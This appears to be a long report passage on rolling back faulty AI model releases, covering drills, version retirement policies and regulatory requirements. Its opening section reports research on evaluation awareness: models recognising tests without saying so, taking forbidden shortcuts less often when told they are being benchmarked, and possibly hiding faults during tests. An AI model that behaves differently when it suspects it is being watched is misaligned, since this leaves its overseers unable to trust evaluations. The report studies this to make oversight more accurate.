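Current models can often tell an evaluation from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could distinguish the two in transcripts at rates well above chance. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so searching a model's answers for remarks about being tested would miss most cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model under assessment so often said it was being tested.

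The evidence on whether telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. When the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

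Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap, with all six models they studied at OpenAI doing worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The line in the Fable experiment also revealed the purpose, so the two findings may be compatible.

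In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some episodes could be both more obviously artificial and easier to handle safely. Kaplan saw no sign in his own data that suspecting a test changed behaviour, as the questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the rest. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

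A model's ability to recognise tests distorts a restoration test less than most evaluations, because a restoration test compares a checkpoint with its own earlier record, and the same weights should be about equally good at recognising the test both times. Comparing a faulty version with an older one is less reliable. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 23 percentage points more often than Fable 5.2 without the added line, and 46 points more often with the line, which made the test recognisable. A company that rolled back from one to the other would measure twice the difference if it used the recognisable test.

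Test awareness can also hide a fault that survived the rollback in another layer, such as the system prompt or user memory. If that fault raises the rate of harmful answers in real use by three percentage points, and the model suppresses them in tests as strongly as Fable 5.2 suppressed its shortcuts, the test would show an increase of only about 0.6 points, well within a one-point margin.

The best protection against a model recognising that it is being tested is to grade random samples of its real answers to users, from before the update and after the rollback. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise includes monitoring of deployed models alongside fixed evaluations. Privacy rules will limit how many conversations a company can read, as they did at Anthropic. Users may also behave differently after a public failure, and many will try to provoke the fault again. The company should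 therefore compare answers to the same kinds of question from both periods, because a change in what users ask could otherwise look like a change in the model.

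## Rollback drills and what they can show

A rollback drill is a planned exercise in which a team carries out a rollback and checks the result. It can reveal a missing file, permission or server while the service is still working normally, whereas a restoration test shows whether a rollback worked only after the company has had to attempt one in an emergency. Hilton advises teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks to do it "just because" and then return to the new release. If the rollback fails, they still have a working version to return to and can look for the fault without keeping users waiting.

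### From a discussion to live traffic

The cheapest drill is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. An organiser might tell the painkiller chatbot's staff that the chatbot began recommending double doses at six on a Friday evening. The staff then say who could order a rollback, which version they would restore and how they would restore it. They may find that only one engineer has permission to carry out the rollback, and that this engineer is on holiday.

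Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT), founded in 2006, began with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. But people in such exercises describe the system as they believe it to be, and they may be wrong. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an account of DiRT from inside Google, reports that when Google first tested its written plan for emergency communication, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. At the next exercise more than 100 people found it, but the call could hold only 40.

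A rehearsal on a copy of the system tests both the software and the staff's beliefs about it. AWS does this when it updates a test fleet and then rolls it all back. For a chatbot, such a rehearsal would show whether the old checkpoint still loads and works with the current harness. However, *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that a test environment's settings can differ significantly from those of the live service. A copy of the chatbot would usually also lack real users' memory notes and the load of real traffic.

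The most realistic drill is an actual rollback on live traffic. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist for machine-learning systems at Google, recommends that operators practise rolling back models when there is no emergency. A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. None of the 28 tests was used by more than 80% of the several dozen Google teams surveyed.

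### Broken recovery paths that drills have found

Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that accidentally exposed a broken rollback. Engineers wanted to find services with hidden dependencies on a test database, so they blocked all access to it, expecting little to happen. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to key systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the permissions change, but failed. They then restored access to the database's replicas by a method they had already tested, while developers fixed a faulty software library. Everything was working again within an hour.

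The rollback procedure was flawed, and nobody had tried it in a test environment. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before tests on this scale.

In another exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View by shutting down a data centre. Some teams planned to move their services to their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters. The shutdown also broke the login systems in unexpected ways, which locked most teams out of their workstations. One internal approvals system moved successfully to another site, but it was useless there because the only people who could approve anything or change the list of approvers were in Mountain View.

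Netflix tests recovery on a smaller scale but more often. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's platform for making one service fail or slow down for a small group of real users. For example, engineers might disable the service that records where a viewer stopped watching, and check that people can still play videos. The engineers were less confident in emergency responses than in the software's normal operation, because emergency responses run less often.

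The experiments revealed several badly chosen time limits and some services that were more essential than their owners had intended. In one case, a program waited too long for a slow service, and the waiting requests used up all the program's capacity. For a while, the program gave everyone a default response without trying the service.

These experiments also missed some kinds of failure, because the tool could simulate only one kind of error at each point. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors, but it did not reproduce an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

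### Cloudflare's programme after its outages

Cloudflare began its Code Orange programme after its outages of November and December 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), security controls kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair in both outages. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a failure of its network can lock out the people trying to fix it. Only a handful of people could use the emergency way in, and it gave access to few tools.

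Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished this work. It had built emergency scripts and backup access to 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, it held a drill on 7 April 2026 with more than 200 staff from across the engineering department. A new communications team also practised giving customers clear and regular updates.

Cloudflare also built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the health of the network and reverses a change automatically if something goes wrong. Separately, a program that receives a data file it can't read should now keep using the old one.

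Cloudflare says that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, because each began with a change that reached the whole network within seconds. But in its report, Cloudflare gives no results from the April drill. It doesn't say how long engineers took to get in through the backup routes, how many of the 18 routes worked at the first attempt, or whether anyone used them to reverse a change. It also gives no pass mark and lists no faults, though it would be surprising if a drill involving 200 people had found none.

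Cloudflare also does not describe a live test of the automatic rollback with a bad file like November's. It could run one by sending a deliberately oversized file to a small part of its network and timing the rollback.

### A drill that cost $7.5 million

Knight Capital, the broker whose order router malfunctioned in 2012, had already lost nearly $7.5 million because of a disaster recovery test in October 2011. The SEC found that Knight ran the test over a weekend using test data, and that one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes when trading began on Monday morning.

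Ending a drill is a kind of rollback, and Knight's failed because test data remained afterwards. The company responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC criticised these measures as too narrow because Knight didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and Knight had no way to test whether those systems were relying on out-of-date data.

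### What AI companies have reported

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asked AI companies how they had prepared for emergencies, and its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) gives the answers of three. xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, both said they could roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours and had successfully tested this in the year before the survey. OpenAI cited its withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o. None of the three said it had held a full live emergency drill.

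A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reported that Z.ai had held at least one such drill. Z.ai had also told the institute that it had a written emergency plan, with a named commander and staff on duty around the clock, but it had not published it.

A search in December 2026 found no AI laboratory that had published the procedure, timings or results of a rollback drill, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI and Z.ai moved real users to an older model or only loaded one on a few spare machines. OpenAI's evidence is better in one respect, because the public saw it carry out a real rollback, but that rollback took about 24 hours, twice the survey's limit.

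### An AI rollback drill, step by step

The following drill applies these lessons to the hypothetical service that gives a million answers an hour. It assumes the company runs its own model. The company plants a harmless habit, opening answers with praise such as "Good question". The habit is easy to count and resembles the flattery that OpenAI's tests missed.

1. **Prepare.** Two or three organisers fine-tune a copy of the current model to praise questions more often. They put it through the usual safety tests, since narrow training can have wide effects, and keep it away from conversations about health or emergencies. They also try out the switch that will stop the drill.
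2. **Plant the change.** On a weekday morning, the organisers give the altered model to 1% of users. Another 1% stay on the current version for comparison.
3. **Wait for somebody to notice.** Staff know that the company holds drills, but not when, or what to look for. If nobody has noticed by the time limit, the organisers record a failure, tell the staff about the habit and continue, so that the rollback still gets a test.
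4. **Restore the old version.** The person on duty decides what to do, and engineers follow the written procedure to move the group to the previous public release. Returning the group to the current version would be too easy a test, because that version is already running on nearly every server.
5. **Time each step.** Logs record the first altered answer, the first report from staff, the decision and the last altered answer.
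6. **Check behaviour and memory.** The team compares the restored version with its own earlier record. It also checks accounts belonging to employees who agreed to take part, in which the altered model has saved notes that the user enjoys praise.
7. **Return to the current version.** The organisers delete the planted notes, block the altered model and search for anything left over. They also keep its answers out of future training data, or the praise could spread as the goblins did.

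The company plants the habit by fine-tuning so that the drill tests its process for restoring the model's weights. If it put the habit in the system prompt instead, it would learn only whether it could restore a prompt.

The altered model's habit of opening answers with praise should be easy to detect. Suppose that 2% of answers normally open this way, and that the altered model does it 30% of the time. The hourly count across the whole service would rise from 20,000 to 22,800, while random variation is typically only about 140. The drill mainly tests whether anyone is tracking this count. It is a poorer test of whether complaints reach the right people, because few users will complain about being praised. The organisers can test that separately by sending invented complaints to customer support.

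The time limits should come from the amount of harm that the company is prepared to let through. If a real fault would cause 1,000 harmful answers an hour and the company sets a limit of 10,000, it has ten hours to allocate. It could allow six for detection, one for the decision and six for the rollback, which counts at half its length:

**6 + 1 + ½ × 6 = 10 hours**

| Part of the drill | Pass | Fail |
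|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff report the habit within six hours | An organiser has to tell them |
| Decision | The person on duty orders a rollback within an hour | Nobody is sure who may order it |
| Restoration | The whole group is on the old version, and the written procedure was enough | Some users still get the altered model, or engineers had to improvise |
| Full scale | Moving all traffic would take at most six hours | It would take longer, or there are too few servers |
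| Behaviour | The restored version matches its earlier record, within a margin set beforehand | Praise is still more common, or a safety score is worse |
| Memory | The test accounts get no extra praise and keep their other notes | The praise continues, or useful notes are missing |
| Return | The current version is back and nothing planted remains in use | Any altered model, note or setting is still active |

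If staff have to improvise during a drill, the procedure has failed, even if the improvisation works. In one Google exercise, a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel during a simulated power cut. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

Companies that build on somebody else's model can run a similar drill on the layers they control. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, has a written procedure for switching its AI features to another model during an outage. GitLab's *AI Gateway* tells staff to redeploy only the latest version of their software, because an older one could remove security fixes. When the outage ends, they should remove only the settings they added.

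### Spare computing capacity

A drill on 1% of traffic can succeed even if the company has far too few servers to restore the old model for everyone. Netflix's test copies are 1% of normal size, and in one example the copy of a 180-server group had two servers. An AI company's drill would need a similarly small share of its servers.

Suppose the current model needs 1,000 servers at the busiest time of day and the company has 200 to spare. It can load the old model onto the spare servers, move a fifth of the traffic to them, and then reload the 200 servers that this frees. If both models need the same number of servers:

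**time to switch ≈ servers in use ÷ spare servers × time to reload a batch**

The switch takes five batches of 30 minutes each, or two and a half hours. With only 50 spare servers, it takes 20 batches, or ten hours, which exceeds the six-hour limit.

An older model may also be less efficient. If it needs 50% more servers than the current model, serving full traffic takes 1,500, but the company has 1,200. The company could then serve only 80% of requests at the busiest time, however long the engineers worked. The drill needs 15 servers, so it would not reveal this shortage.

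The team should measure how many requests each server can handle with the old model and calculate how many servers it would need at peak traffic. It can check the result by sending a heavy load of recorded requests to a few servers and discarding the answers. If there isn't enough capacity, the company can reserve more, or decide in advance which features to turn off during a rollback. Extra capacity is most useful just after a release, before the company has had time to find the new version's faults.

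### How much a successful drill proves

One success is weak evidence that a rollback is reliable. By the reasoning used earlier for harmful answers, if *n* drills in a row succeed, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is:

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If no drill fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rollback's failure rate is 95% after one drill and 22% after 12. A company that drills every month for a year without a failure therefore can't rule out that its rollback fails one time in five. The calculation also assumes that no release during the year breaks the rollback process.

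Drills are much better at finding faults than at showing that rollback is reliable. If a rollback fails one time in five, 12 drills have a 93% chance of including at least one failure. It therefore makes sense to hold small drills often and vary them, restoring the weights in one month and a filter in the next. Repeating one successful drill would provide little evidence about the other layers.

### The cost to users and to security

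The main objection to live drills is that they disrupt a working service. *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. DiRT also takes hundreds of staff several days. An AI drill deliberately gives some users a worse model and then an older one without their consent.

Netflix exposes few people to its experiments, and only for a short time. Each experiment typically affects 1% of users, and together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most 5% of traffic in a region. They run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at work, and stop automatically if customers are having too much trouble. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) gives an earlier example that used 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes, half of it as an unaffected comparison group.

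In the AI drill, 1% of traffic over six hours is 60,000 answers, about 17,000 of which would contain praise they otherwise wouldn't. That seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of finding a broken rollback, if a real fault would cause 1,000 harmful answers an hour.

Basiri and colleagues point out that an experiment on a small share of users could miss a fault affecting only one brand of television, because so few of the participants would own one. Including more of those owners would expose more of them to the fault, which Netflix was reluctant to do. An AI company could instead use test accounts to cover rare languages and unusual settings.

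Drills can also delay urgent security fixes by occupying the engineers or release tools needed for them. Cloudflare used to send configuration changes everywhere within seconds, partly to stay ahead of attackers. A drill should therefore end immediately when an urgent fix is needed. Netflix similarly forbids experiments while it is moving traffic away from a region in trouble.

Restoring an older model could also bring back a weakness that the company has since repaired. If the repair was in a filter, engineers can leave the current filter in place during the drill. If it was in the weights, they should rehearse on a copy or roll back to a later version. They would face the same problem in a real rollback, so it helps to discover it beforehand.

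For a small operator, 1% of traffic may be too little to measure. A chatbot that gives 5,000 answers a day would produce only 50 altered answers in that time, or about 12 in six hours. Its operator would learn more by rehearsing on a copy and then briefly switching the whole service to the previous version at a quiet time when engineers are on duty.

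## What version policies, safety frameworks and laws require

An operator that builds on another company's model may be unable to roll back in an emergency, even if it practises every month, because the provider may have withdrawn the old version. Providers publish rules on how long each version stays available, and researchers and governments have written broader rules for correcting AI systems that misbehave. A plan for undoing a harmful change is easy to require and write, so the important question about each rule is whether it also requires someone to show that the plan works.

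### What a pinned version fixes

A pinned version is a fixed model version that a customer selects by name, so that it doesn't change without notice. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, every Claude model name refers to a pinned version, including newer names without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. Many developers wrongly assume that these undated names will switch to later versions. Anthropic explains that older Claude models also had short names that pointed to the latest dated version.

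OpenAI and Google also offer some model names that they switch from one model to another. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one called chat-latest, which points to the latest model in ChatGPT for paying users. OpenAI changed it on 24 November 2026, expects to keep changing it, and recommends other models for commercial products. Google switched a similar name, gemini-flash-latest, to a different model in January 2026 and again in May. An operator that uses one of these names receives every update immediately, including any faults, and can't return to the earlier model under that name.

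*Backward compatibility*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation for developers, warns that the same prompt could work differently in two dated versions of GPT-4o. It recommends using pinned versions together with evaluations.

Pinning also leaves much of the system free to change. The server faults of summer 2025 made Claude's answers worse even though the weights behind each name were the same. Settings can change too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists three settings that control the randomness of answers, including temperature. The API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects all three for every model.

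This could interfere with a rollback. For example, the operator of the painkiller chatbot might have run Opus 4.6 at a low temperature to keep its answers consistent, then moved to a newer model and the newer API. If the operator went back to Opus 4.6 but stayed on the new API, any request that included the old temperature would fail. Deleting the setting would get the chatbot working again, but its answers would vary more than they did before. To restore the combination it had tested, the operator would have to return to the older API as well.

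Some operators also keep their own records with the provider. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts and run evaluations on its servers. In June 2026 it announced that it would shut down both services on 30 November, which gave customers nearly six months to move their work. A customer that missed the deadline could lose the only copy of its last known good prompt, and would have to rebuild its evaluations elsewhere before testing a restored model.

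### When the old version is retired

The three companies differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model and in how they handle later requests for it.

| | Notice before retirement | A recent example | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5, 183 days | They fail |
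| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Opus 4.5, 60 days | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | Varies | Gemini 3.7 Flash, no earlier notice in the changelog | A newer model answers them |

OpenAI's minimum notice periods have an exception for safety or legal compliance, and they also don't seem to cover every case. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027. The three months' notice is half the minimum for a general model, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice.

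Operators who fine-tuned GPT-4o on their own data will lose those versions the day GPT-4o retires, because a fine-tuned model retires with its base model. Replacing them will also be harder, because OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning for the last customers who still have access on 6 January, eight days before GPT-4o retires. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated servers that keep a retired model running.

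Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days' notice of every model retirement it has announced since December 2025. In early 2025, it gave Claude 2 users six months' notice. Its retirement dates apply only to the platforms it runs itself. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages, so a model that an operator relies on for rollback could be retired on one cloud while still available on another. Anthropic emails a warning to customers who use the model through the Claude API, but advises those on cloud platforms to look up the date themselves.

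A retirement notice is meant to give customers time to move forward, but it also limits how long they can go back. For an operator that starts testing the replacement on the day of the announcement:

**days in which it can go back = days of notice − days of testing before the switch**

An operator that tested for 45 days would have had 138 days to return to GPT-5 but would have only 15 to return to Opus 4.5. Fifteen days may be too few, since Anthropic took 34 to reverse its change to Claude Code's reasoning effort. The most careful operators test for longest, so they have the least time left to return to the old model. They can avoid this by testing each replacement when it comes out instead of waiting for the old model's retirement notice.

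Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 8 October, eight weeks after releasing 3.7, it began sending every request for that model to 3.8 instead. The changelog has no earlier warning of this, though Google may have told customers by other means.

An operator might switch to 3.8 on the day it becomes available, then discover on 10 October that the new version is giving dangerous advice about painkillers. The operator changes the name in its settings back to 3.7. The chatbot answers normally and the operator's records show the old version in service, but the answers still come from 3.8. An error message would have taken the chatbot offline, but the operator would have known at once that its rollback had failed.

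Automatic routing helps customers who miss the announcement, because their products keep working, although they may work differently. Releasebot, a site that republishes software companies' announcements, has two later examples in *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to 3.8 Flash, which handles some tools and settings differently. Google announced that change 29 days in advance. From 15 December, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, which can think for longer on difficult tasks and so cost more and respond more slowly. Google gave 14 days' notice of that change, two months after it introduced Argon as its most capable model.

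Google Cloud had a different rule in May 2026. It blocked new access to a model one month before retiring it, and a request for a retired model would typically return an error. An operator therefore has to know which Google service it is using to predict how a rollback would fail.

Developers can withdraw tools as quickly as models. On 17 September Google replaced its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, with a new version whose built-in tools had different names and inputs. It planned to shut down the old version 18 days later. An operator that ran those tools on its own computers had to rewrite part of its harness to upgrade. To return to the old version during those 18 days, it would also have had to restore the old harness.

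A model can also be available in general but not to a particular customer. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on a Google forum, describes a family wellness app that must process its data in Canada. The newer models that Google recommended seemed to be available only through global, American and European locations. An operator with a similar obligation should check that its rollback target is still offered in the required location.

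Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models carries safety risks. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term, even after it retires them, and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. This preserves the files a rollback needs but doesn't give customers a way to use them. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, so it would have to find servers for an old model before anyone could return to it.

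An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no such deadline. Nobody can recall its copy, which is dangerous if the model is harmful but useful if it is the last known good version.

### Users who want the old version back

Even when an old version is available, some users will object to the company's choice of version. In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them. In August, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back the same month. It later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

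A study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School measured the reaction by classifying 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). The team compared posts from the 30 days before a major update with posts from the 30 days after it. ChatGPT's update was the launch of GPT-5, and Replika's was the removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors.

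| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |
| Replika | 13% | 38% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 15% of posts about this kind of loss on the ChatGPT forum, and 20% on the Replika forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

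The researchers counted words and did not diagnose anybody. People who post on these forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, as De Freitas acknowledges. The comparison also can't show whether warning people helps, because OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and Replika's change was abrupt, but Replika's users also had more intimate relationships with the product.

Still, the findings suggest that a rollback may not return users to where they were. If a company withdraws a flattering model after four days, few people will have grown attached to it, but after four months many may have, and restoring the old version will feel to them like another loss. A company that expects protests may delay a correction it ought to make. It may also be tempted to bring back a model because people miss it, but popularity is poor evidence of safety, as OpenAI learned when users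 in its A/B test preferred the flattering version.

The regulator was worried about minors, but Replika's change also took the feature away from many adults, including subscribers in other countries. A narrower correction might have protected minors and upset fewer adults, if Replika could reliably tell them apart.

### A toolbox of corrections

Narrow corrections of this kind are central to *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 plan for responding to dangerous behaviour in released models. O'Brien and colleagues sort possible responses into five types, which a developer can combine. The last column of the table applies them to the painkiller chatbot.

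| Type | Examples in the plan | For the painkiller chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Let only hospital pharmacists use it |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Slow down the flow of bad answers |
| Restrict abilities | Filter outputs, or shorten the text the model can take in | Block any answer that gives a dose |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or limit the model's tools | Refuse medical questions |
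| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, or destroy it | Take the chatbot offline |

Few of these measures restore an earlier version. They mostly limit what the current system can do or who can use it, so they are closer to kill switches than to rollbacks. This makes them useful when the developer has no last known good version or doesn't yet know which change caused the harm. The plan also lists training a dangerous ability out of a model, but notes that one common method only steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability. The retraining experiments described earlier support that caution.

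The plan has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the conditions that will trigger a correction, decides who is responsible and arranges substitutes for customers who depend on the model. In monitoring, the developer watches how the model behaves and how people use it. In execution, it chooses and applies a correction, tells the authorities and moves customers to the substitutes. In recovery, it repairs the model, restores the service and uses what it learned to improve the earlier stages. O'Brien and colleagues adapted these stages from a guide by NIST, the American standards institute, on handling computer security incidents.

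Some corrections could start automatically, for instance when a failure spreads too quickly for people to respond. Others would need a person to start them, because the automatic checks had missed the problem or the decision needed careful thought.

Two invented scenarios illustrate the plan. In the first, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. This makes it practical to build agents that work for long periods, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few approved customers, such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the people responsible and adding safeguards before raising the limit again.

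Restoring the limit rolls back a setting and doesn't require changing the model. The software that people wrote while the limit was higher still exists, but it is less useful until the company removes the limit again. If the restriction is temporary, the company will also have to remove it safely later.

In the second scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get round the filters on a more capable one, which begins to give out dangerous biological information. Its developer removes all access, even for approved customers, because attackers could break into their accounts. Before restoring the service, the developer tests whether the problem is gone and may ask outsiders to certify the result. This goes further than a written plan because somebody has to examine the repaired system.

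O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to use these tools. A correction can damage a company's reputation, cost it money and expose it to legal claims. A cautious company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less cautious one. The longer a model has been in service, the more products depend on it, and in some industries removing it suddenly could cause deaths.

The paper's examples of models that were easier to withdraw are Tay, which Microsoft shut down after 16 hours, and Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. The comparison suggests that companies will find it hardest to withdraw their most widely used models, which can also do the most harm if they go wrong.

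The plan recommends that developers agree on corrections with customers in advance, through contracts, to make them easier. OpenAI achieves some of this effect by telling customers, in the safety exception to its retirement policy, that they may lose a model at short notice. A safety problem at the provider could therefore remove an operator's rollback target just when the operator needs one. The plan's arrangements for substitutes are meant for this situation. An operator could test a second model in advance and keep a prompt ready for it.

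The plan is a proposal, so no company has to follow it. It also covers only models the developer still controls, not those with openly published weights.

### Standards with and without rollback

NIST also publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. O'Brien and colleagues cite a passage on how organisations can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use. An organisation could follow that passage without rolling back to an earlier version, because it could replace the system with something new or shut it down.

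The Australian government's standard for AI systems is more explicit. One part of it, *Statement 36*, is about introducing new versions and rolling them back safely. It addresses government agencies and has four criteria:

1. Define a strategy for introducing and rolling back versions, which should protect data from corruption.
2. Shift traffic gradually between the old and new versions, so that demand doesn't overwhelm the new one.
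3. Test regularly and check that a service is stable before sending traffic to it.
4. Have a mechanism to "revert to the last stable version in case of failure".

The fourth criterion includes an automatic rollback for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance. For any other failure, people have to analyse the problem and decide what to do.

Several of these provisions address problems that have occurred elsewhere. The first accounts for the fact that a rollback can damage data, as software engineers have long known. The second also lets an agency return quickly to the old version, because moving traffic gradually requires keeping that version running during the change. The fourth shortens decision-making, which took up most of the delay when Anthropic reversed its reasoning setting.

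The four criteria also describe only what agencies "should" do, and none includes a test of the rollback itself. The tests in the third criterion check whether a service is working before users reach it. An agency could therefore meet all four criteria with a rollback mechanism it had never used, much as Cloudflare had a kill switch that nobody had tried on one type of rule.

The word "stable" may also lead agencies to look for the wrong thing, because the usual health checks don't detect dangerous advice. The automatic rollback will help only if the agency has defined such advice as a critical failure and can detect it.

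Agencies that use commercial models also risk losing their rollback target when the provider retires it. In October 2026, an agency that had built a service on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 could have written a sound strategy naming that version as its rollback target. The version stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November, but the strategy would still have looked complete to anyone who read it without trying it. With some providers, software could warn staff when a rollback target is about to expire. OpenAI's API, for example, can report a model's shutdown date.

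### Annual reviews and a chief executive's signature

American financial regulation goes beyond requiring a plan. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to stock exchanges. Its first requirements took effect on 14 July 2011. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's order against the broker that lost more than $460 million in 2012, sets out the rule's main duties.

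A firm must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its trading, including controls that prevent mistaken orders. It must keep a written description of them. At least once a year it must review its business to make sure the controls are effective overall, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

These duties concern controls in general rather than rollback specifically, but the SEC interpreted them broadly enough to fault Knight for not checking how it installed new code or what old code it had left on its servers.

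Knight's compliance department began the first of its reviews before the rule took effect, and concluded that the firm complied. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't ask what would happen if the order router malfunctioned, so they didn't notice that it lacked the controls it needed. A laboratory could make the same mistake by proving that it can restore a model's weights and system prompt without asking whether it can also undo changes to user memory.

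Knight's first written description of its controls was incomplete, and a later version left out an important trading group. Staff had to spend much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate the controls. They also disagreed about whether their own procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to establish that the controls existed.

Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice this drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error. The SEC decided that such a certificate was not enough, because a firm can have a process for meeting a requirement without meeting it.

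That distinction applies to rollbacks. "We have a rollback procedure" is the same kind of statement as the one Knight's chief executive signed. A more useful statement would say which version engineers restored, when they did it and how long it took, and give the results of the test afterwards. The rule doesn't require quite that much, since a firm can show that its controls are reasonably designed without staging a failure to see whether they work.

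A correct certificate might not have prevented Knight's loss either. The chief executive signed in March, and Knight began installing the faulty release in late July. An annual review can't cover software that engineers write after it. For a chatbot, it would make more sense to tie reviews to releases, as with rollback tests, than to a fixed schedule, although fully reviewing every small prompt change would be expensive.

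The rule did allow the SEC to penalise Knight for its poor reviews and defective certificate as well as for the trading failure. In principle, the SEC could have acted on the reviews and certificate before Knight lost any money. Senior managers who must sign a statement also have a personal reason to ask whether it is true, though the eight supporting certificates suggest that people can sign without reading closely.

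After the failure, the SEC imposed a stricter check. Knight had to pay for an independent consultant, whom the SEC's staff could reject, to examine how it developed and installed software, controlled its order routers and responded to incidents. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, so Knight couldn't edit the findings before the SEC saw them.
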